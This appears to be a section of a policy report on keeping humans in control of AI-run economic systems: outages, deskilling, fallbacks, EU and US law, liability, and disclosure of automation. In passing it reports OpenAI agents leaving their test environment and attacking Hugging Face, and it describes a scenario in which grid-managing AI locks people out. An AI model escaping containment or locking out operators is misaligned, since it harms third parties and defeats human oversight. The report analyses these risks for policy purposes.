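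Organisations also come to depend on the same few suppliers. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that days of major disruption on leading AI platforms rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. It counted a day as a major disruption if user reports exceeded ten times the service's normal volume. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, so the rise reflects problems at one supplier more than a general decline in reliability. Companies that rely on that supplier for their office work are still exposed to those disruptions.

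Hiring a second AI supplier may not help if both rely on the same infrastructure. Proto Thema's *Αποκαταστάθηκαν σε μεγάλο βαθμό τα προβλήματα σε ChatGPT, Claude, Grok και Gemini*, a Greek news report, describes how all four services failed at almost the same time. The timing suggested a fault in shared data centres or internet routing, though nobody had confirmed the cause. The programming tool Cursor also had problems because it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic.

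People may find it hardest to stop depending on systems that only other AI systems can maintain. AWS engineers could trace the October fault because people understood how the program was supposed to work. If agents write and repair most of a company's software, its staff may need an agent to identify a failure, and that agent may run on the cloud service that is down. AI could also make recovery faster, because an agent can read a million lines of unfamiliar code and explain them to an engineer. But this works only if the company has an agent that the failure has not affected and that people have reason to trust.

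### Evidence that people lose skills

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, but the result suggests people keep physical skills longer than the ability to work out what is going on.

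A rare emergency can require people to take over work that automation normally does. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Their difficulty was more a lack of practice than the loss of a skill, because the autopilot normally did this work.

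More recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

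The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the earlier unaided rate, which makes explanations such as a busier clinic harder to dismiss. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have become less watchful, which would be easier to reverse.

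People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skill. In an Anthropic experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. Participants who asked the AI to explain ideas learned more than those who had it write the code. A company can therefore influence how much its staff learn, but it has to want them to learn work the AI already does.

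### A three-month electricity shortage

The outages above ended within days. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers failures that people might not be able to end so soon. It grades events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt.

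| Degree | Harm | Whether people can contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Less than about $1.4 billion | Easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Anything between the other two degrees | With difficulty, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Total, such as human extinction | Never |

The $1.4 billion comes from a threshold that the American government set in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, so the PocketOS deletion would not qualify. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for the damage to be estimated in dollars. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict.

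Dollar cost is a poor measure of persistence, however. The insurer Parametrix put the CrowdStrike outage's direct cost to large American companies at $5.4 billion, well above the threshold, but technicians had repaired most of the damage within two weeks. Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so a short failure scores the same as a long one that costs as much. They also leave out gradual disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain.

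In one of the bounded scenarios, AI systems that manage electricity cause longer and longer blackouts, and some of the systems lock people out by 2028. To estimate the cost, Stix and colleagues assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months.

| | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet | 5% | 15% |
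| Electricity not supplied | 82 million MWh | 246 million MWh |
| Assumed loss per MWh | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Total loss | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The average of the two totals is $2.26 trillion. Stix and colleagues assumed the size of the shortfall without modeling a power grid, and they call the assumption conservative. The loss per megawatt-hour comes from a Texas study of outages lasting 8 to 16 hours. Over three months, people could lower that loss by buying generators and moving work to the hours when they have power, but shortages of water, medicine and fuel could build up and raise it.

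The two economies together produce about $50 trillion a year, or roughly $7,600 for each megawatt-hour they use. In the estimate, each missing megawatt-hour therefore costs between 1.3 and 2 times that amount. That is plausible for sudden blackouts but high for planned cuts, which can spare hospitals and fall on less valuable uses. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Japanese government ordered large electricity users in the Tokyo area and the north-east to cut peak demand by 15% over the summer. Factories moved shifts to nights and weekends, and national output grew that quarter as the country recovered from the earthquake.

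The shortage's three-month length matters most for the question of control. By the same arithmetic, a shortage that people ended in a week would cost about $170 billion, one-thirteenth as much. The $2.26 trillion is therefore best read as the cost of people being unable to end the shortage for three months. Grid operators who still control their equipment can restore power in much less than a week. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power shortly after midday, and operators had rebuilt the network by about four the next morning, using connections to neighbouring countries and power stations that can start without outside electricity.

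Stix and colleagues argue that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because an aligned system can still malfunction. Once AI has enough access to critical systems to cause a disaster, society has to stay prepared for as long as that access lasts.

### The price of a fallback

A fallback is a way to keep a system working, by hand or with simpler tools, after people switch off its AI. Suppose a port operator could keep one for $40 million a year, and that it would prevent a $3 billion loss that has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected saving is

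0.02 × $3 billion = $60 million a year,

so the fallback is worth $20 million a year more than it costs. But the port has the same incentive problem as a company deciding whether to check its AI's work. If it bears only half of the loss, the fallback saves it only $30 million, so it would gain $10 million a year by dropping the fallback, while everyone else would lose $30 million. The port would have to bear at least two-thirds of the loss before the fallback paid for itself.

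Even a firm that bears the whole loss may be tempted to go without a fallback. If the risk of a disaster is 2% a year, there is a 62% chance that none happens by 2050 (0.98²⁴), and the port would then have spent $960 million on a fallback it never used. A manager who stays for five years has a 90% chance of leaving before any disaster. In the meantime, competitors that keep no spare capacity will look more efficient. The 2% estimate is also hard to check. If the true figure were 1%, the fallback would not be worth its cost, and one port's history is far too short to show which figure is right.

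This calculation also assumes that the fallback works. If nobody rehearses it and it works only half the time, it costs $40 million but saves an expected $30 million, a loss even for society as a whole. If another $5 million a year for drills raises its chance of working to 90%, it costs $45 million and saves an expected $54 million. A firm short of money might cut the drills first, and the fallback could then cost more than it saves.

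### What a credible fallback needs

A control room with ten posts needs about 50 trained staff, because staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. They need regular turns doing the real work without AI. The pilots' results suggest practice should focus on diagnosing faults and keeping track of the situation, since people seem to lose these abilities sooner than manual skills.

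**Drills.** A useful drill lasts longer than the stocks and stored data that hide a failure. If a warehouse has a day's worth of printed picking lists, switching off its software for an hour proves very little. Drills should also cover systems that return wrong data, not only systems that stop responding. During the AWS failure, the support site could bypass a faulty account system only if that system failed to respond. The account system returned invalid data instead, so the site locked out legitimate customers, who could not open support requests.

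**Separate suppliers.** If two AI services are each unavailable 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, that rises to about nine and a half hours. A company therefore has to ask its suppliers what they depend on. It should also keep its backups where the agent's credentials cannot delete them, and its emergency instructions outside the system they describe.

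To take control back safely, people need a tested sequence for shutting systems down and restarting them. If a retailer switches off its forecasting agent before its ordering agent, the ordering agent may keep placing orders based on missing or old forecasts. Staff should stop the ordering agent first, save a readable list of orders already on their way, and then stop the forecasting agent. Restarting needs as much care, because work piles up during the outage. A depot that receives 100 orders an hour and can handle 110 will have 1,000 orders waiting after a ten-hour stop, and will need 100 hours to clear them. If it could handle 150 an hour, it would need 20 hours.

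## Laws and institutions for keeping people in charge

A port that bears only half the loss from a failure has a financial reason to drop its fallback. A law can remove that reason by requiring the fallback or by making the port pay for all the harm. Most existing AI law does neither. It protects individuals from bad decisions and dangerous machines but leaves out much of the buying, routing and scheduling that an economy depends on.

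### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that develop "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards must match the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. The developer can build them into the system or specify them for the user organisation to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to do five things, which the table illustrates for an official who reviews benefit claims.

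| Duty in Article 14 | What it could mean for the official |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Knows that it misreads some payslips, and notices a jump in refusals |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Knows how often colleagues have approved wrong recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows what a risk score of 0.8 means and what raised it |
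| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Can grant a claim that the system rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Can pause refusals while approved payments continue |

When a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

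These duties cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well, but they set no minimum time per case and do little about an overseer's incentives. An office could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and still pay them by the number of files they close. Knowing about automation bias also doesn't remove it.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring or welfare, and the later one is for AI in regulated products. Under the Act as adopted, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities have to bring theirs into line by August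 2030.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, another law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

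Companies cannot always avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token human. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal found that Uber's dismissals of several drivers were automated decisions, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. But the drivers had to go to court to prove this, and most people who receive a refusal letter never learn how involved a person was in the decision.

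The two laws cover economic and logistical systems unevenly.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering or a lorry's route | No | No |
| Warehouse tasks assigned by each worker's behaviour | Yes | Only if the effect is serious and no person decides |
| Safety controls for electricity, water or road traffic | Yes | No |
| Choosing the cheapest mix of power stations | Probably not | No |
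| Driverless lorry | Not directly, because separate vehicle rules apply | No |
| Granting or reclaiming welfare benefits | Yes | Yes, if no person decides |
| Picking the winner of a public tender | No | Rarely, since most bidders are companies |

The power station entry is uncertain because the Act covers "safety components" of the grid, which its preamble limits to parts that protect people or equipment and that the grid does not need to function. The grid does need dispatch software like PJM's, so the Act probably would not cover it. It is also unclear whether the Act would have covered Robodebt, since the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The GDPR would have covered it, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple.

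Agents are hard to classify under the Act because it sorts systems by their intended use, and a general office agent may both book travel and rank job applicants. If a company uses such an agent for a high-risk purpose, it can take on the developer's legal duties, although it knows far less about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen this gap in knowledge, and that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems with a human user better than systems meant to work without one.

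### The White House Accord and the California suit

The United States has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that refuses an assessment breaks no law. It also does not cover the ports and payroll offices that use these companies' systems.

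OpenAI has named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team is allowed to publish both its findings and the limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of what Sam Altman pledged in September. Altman had promised assessors the same access as employees, and no regulator can hold OpenAI to that promise.

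A binding federal law would be difficult to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but this support has not yet produced such a majority in Congress.

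Courts can act without a new law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called it one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. No court has yet tested these allegations.

In the dispute over foreseeability, a developer can argue that nobody told the agents to break into anything or could have predicted the route they took. California can answer that a company need not foresee the exact route if it knows that capable agents sometimes leave their test environment. If the court agrees with California, developers in general will have much more reason to pay for containment. The case would still not settle who is liable when a developer sells an agent to a haulier and the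 haulier gives it poor instructions.

The suit also exposes a gap in California's rules. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Regulators may therefore learn less from failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

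### Identifying agents

Several researchers, including Alan Chan, have proposed that AI agents carry identifiers, much as lorries carry number plates. A supplier that receives an agent's order could look up who runs the agent, which model it uses and what it has permission to buy. The AI Act will require developers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, but customers may run thousands of agents with these systems, and the database will not list each one.

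Identification would be most useful when something goes wrong in many places at once. If one model had a fault, a register would show which firms used it and whom to call, but not whether any single order was sensible.

A government could never keep a complete list of AI agents, because criminals would not register theirs and anyone can copy an agent in seconds. It may not need a complete list, because banks, marketplaces and cloud companies could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, as ports can refuse a ship without papers. Regulators would then have to supervise only those businesses. A harder problem is deciding what counts as one agent when a program starts 50 copies of itself for an afternoon. Detailed public records would also let competitors see what a firm is buying, so access would have to be limited.

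### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, even if regulators don't know how to prevent it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews an American framework in which a federal body must evaluate new models before release. That body cannot block a release, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluation is late. The paper therefore treats liability for severe harm as the backstop for the framework's other duties.

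But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would partly solve this problem. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets has a one-in-5,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident.

- Without insurance, it can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is $10 million / 5,000 = $2,000 a year.
- With full insurance, the premium must cover at least $2 billion / 5,000 = $400,000 a year.

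If a better fallback halves the risk, the insured firm can save $200,000 a year, while the uninsured firm can save $1,000. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the fallback before anything goes wrong, whereas courts enforce liability only after the harm.

But insurers may not want this business. Suppose one covers 1,000 firms for $20 million each, again with a one-in-5,000 risk. It needs about $4 million a year in premiums to cover expected claims. If failures are independent, it pays about one claim every five years, but if all the firms use the same faulty model, it could owe $20 billion in a single day, or 5,000 years of premiums. Governments have dealt with similar risks in nuclear power by capping liability and pooling the industry's money, but a cap moves part of the loss back to the public.

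Insurers also cannot set a fair premium if they do not know which safeguards a developer has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that insurers, like investors and policymakers, need reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist. Liability also covers some kinds of harm better than others. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and let individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data. But a factory that loses a month's sales because a supplier's AI agent failed would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

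### Companies that run themselves

Company law usually assumes that a person is in charge. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every corporate director to be human. A registry can easily enforce such a rule, but a director can still sign whatever the software proposes.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers what happens when nobody is in charge of an AI system. A program could collect articles, email them to subscribers as a newsletter, take payments and pay for its own servers. If the record of its owner disappeared, the program would keep running. Some people might lose the record deliberately, because a government cannot easily tax income it cannot trace. If a tax-filing service costs $8 per customer to run and its owner wants $2 of profit after a 21% tax, the price has to be about $10.53 (8 + 2/0.79). An identical service with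 a hidden owner can charge $10, and may gradually take the market.

Fagan uses old property rules to decide who owns the program. If it can be traced to its creator or to a private server, it belongs to the creator or the server's owner. If it runs untraceably on a cloud service, it belongs to whoever first gains access and takes custody. When capturing it would cost more than it is worth, a government could pay a bounty. For a program worth $30,000 that costs $50,000 to capture, the bounty would have to exceed $20,000.

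These rules would give every such system an owner whom the state can tax and sue. They would also reward people for breaking into software, and a thief could claim that a competitor's program had looked abandoned. More importantly for human control, a new owner would be legally responsible for the program but may understand it no better than anyone else, and so may be unable to direct it.

### Reporting how much is automated

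*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI companies usually use their most capable systems internally before anyone else can use them. Outsiders may therefore not know how many decisions about future models are still made by people. To address this, Apollo Research's *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, published on 23 November 2026, calls for reports to the government on how much of their work AI companies have automated, according to Mowshowitz's summary. OpenAI also thinks the law should require companies to publish indicators of this automation. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

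Anthropic has voluntarily published some figures. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude can take a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. About 30,000 agents are at work in the company at any time. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* adds that no measured part of the research was fully autonomous. Anthropic also proposes reporting how much agent activity it monitors, how long reviews take and how often the agents' behaviour is flagged.

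The figures on oversight may be more useful than the 26%, because a company could let AI lead half of its research and review it carefully, or let AI lead a tenth and review none of it. But all the figures depend on definitions that the company chooses, and a company that expects regulation above 30% has a reason to choose definitions that keep its figure below that. Outside auditors could check the count, but they can publish only what their access terms allow. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that when METR studied how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

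Reports do not stop anything by themselves, but they require less of officials than technical standards would, which is an advantage while officials know so little. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, Dean Ball wrote that the public was relying on faith in the AI companies. But he opposed safety standards at that time because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones. A government could extend the same kind of reporting to ports, banks and benefit offices, where it would show how quickly decisions were moving from people to software.

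### Who does the overseeing

All these measures could succeed and still leave control with very few people. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho asks who will control those who control AI. His paper *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which governments, under pressure from foreign rivals, exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies then absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. Humans would remain in charge throughout, but the companies could paralyse a country by cutting off its access to AI.

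Carvalho mainly proposes competition policy and changes to political institutions. He acknowledges that whether a leading company could hold a country to ransom depends on how well it is protected from competitors. If rivals can copy the best models cheaply, no company could do so. He also expects elites to lose their reasons to support democracy once they no longer need workers, and cheap models would not prevent that.

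Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, raises a similar concern, starting from the pandemic. Some people could work from home because their jobs consisted of handling information, while others had to look after things on site. Earlier technology created more information jobs, because motors replaced physical labour and the telegraph supported mental work. The educated middle class that held these jobs may have helped democracy to spread. AI can replace these jobs, and Myerson expects larger organisations with fewer people directing them. He suggests taxing AI to subsidise education and strengthening the local foundations of political institutions.

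Human control of AI can lack democratic control, as American officials have already shown. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) describes an executive order under which developers give a government group access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The White House said it would keep the framework secret. While officials were drafting the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. De Mooy accepts that such reviews are reasonable but wants public thresholds and deadlines. Export rules for encryption have long worked this way, with published limits on the strength of the code and classified methods for assessing it.

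### Income and influence

Economic policy also affects who has influence. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, written for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare eleven policies. They consider welfare and resilience separately from agency and democratic empowerment, which is useful because a policy can do well on welfare and badly on agency. They also consider how feasible each policy is and whether it would hold up in different futures.

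*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, assesses 24 measures and makes a negative income tax the centre of its strategy. Under such a tax, the state might guarantee everyone $15,000 a year and withdraw 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no work would receive $15,000, someone who earns $20,000 would receive another $5,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $30,000. Everybody could buy food and pay rent, but they would still depend on the state, which is the weakness that Kulveit and colleagues see in sharing out the profits from AI.

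Giving people capital as well as income might preserve more of their influence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as options if AI replaces much human labour, but says the company is less certain what to do in that case. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* discusses combining shared ownership of capital with kill switches, so that people could withhold capital as they can now withhold labour.

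Share ownership gives people less power than it seems to. Each of 200 million equal shareholders would have one vote in 200 million, and professional managers would probably cast most of the votes. People might also sell their shares in a bad year. Citizens could credibly threaten to use the kill switches only if they could live without the machines for longer than the owners or officials on the other side.

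### When human approval makes decisions worse

People who want fewer approval rules have a reasonable case. Approval takes time, and some decisions lose their value within minutes. Reviewers can also overrule correct decisions. Suppose a system gets 2% of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of these errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 3.7%,

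nearly twice the rate without a reviewer. For review to reduce errors, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 1.2% of the correct decisions. If the system improved until it erred only 0.5% of the time, that limit would fall to 0.3%. A rule that helps today could therefore do harm in ten years without anyone changing a word of it.

But some errors do more harm than others. In the same example, review prevents 1.2 of the system's errors per 100 decisions and adds 2.9 human ones. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, it is still worthwhile if a machine error does at least two and a half times as much harm as a human one. That is plausible when the machine wrongly cuts off a family's income and the reviewer wrongly pays some families too much, but much less plausible for restocking shelves. Lawmakers can also require review only when somebody asks for it, as the GDPR does in some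 cases. The people affected often know facts that the system lacks, although those who most need help may be the least likely to appeal.

Self-determination is also a reason to involve people, apart from accuracy. Amodei argues that it should come before efficiency. That argument supports having people decide what a benefit system is for, even if software judges each claim better than an official would, but not having a person approve every pallet.

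### Rules in one country

A country can require careful oversight and lose business to one that does not. Suppose two countries each score 3 if both are cautious and 2 if both race ahead. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. An agreement helps only if they can check it. If a country that secretly races is caught with probability *p*, and the other then races too, cheating is worth

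4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p,

which is less than 3 when *p* is above one half. The example assumes that racing alone is attractive. A government that thought it might lose control of its own AI would have a reason to be cautious whatever its rivals did.

Some proposals therefore emphasize verification. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to develop technology for checking agreements between countries that do not trust each other. They also think any rule should avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. Their fuller report for the Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. China may see this effort as a reason to race, which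 would make the talks harder.

Rules on using AI are harder to escape than rules on training it, because a company can move training abroad but a port, a hospital or a benefits office stays where it is. The EU's AI Act makes use of this by covering companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU, and systems whose output people use there. A foreign developer has to comply or give up the large European market, which would be expensive.

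That leverage weakens if Europe cannot do without the product. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) points out that the EU leads in digital regulation but depends heavily on outside suppliers for its AI infrastructure. If one model ran half of the continent's payrolls, for example, a regulator that threatened to ban it would need another way to get people paid.
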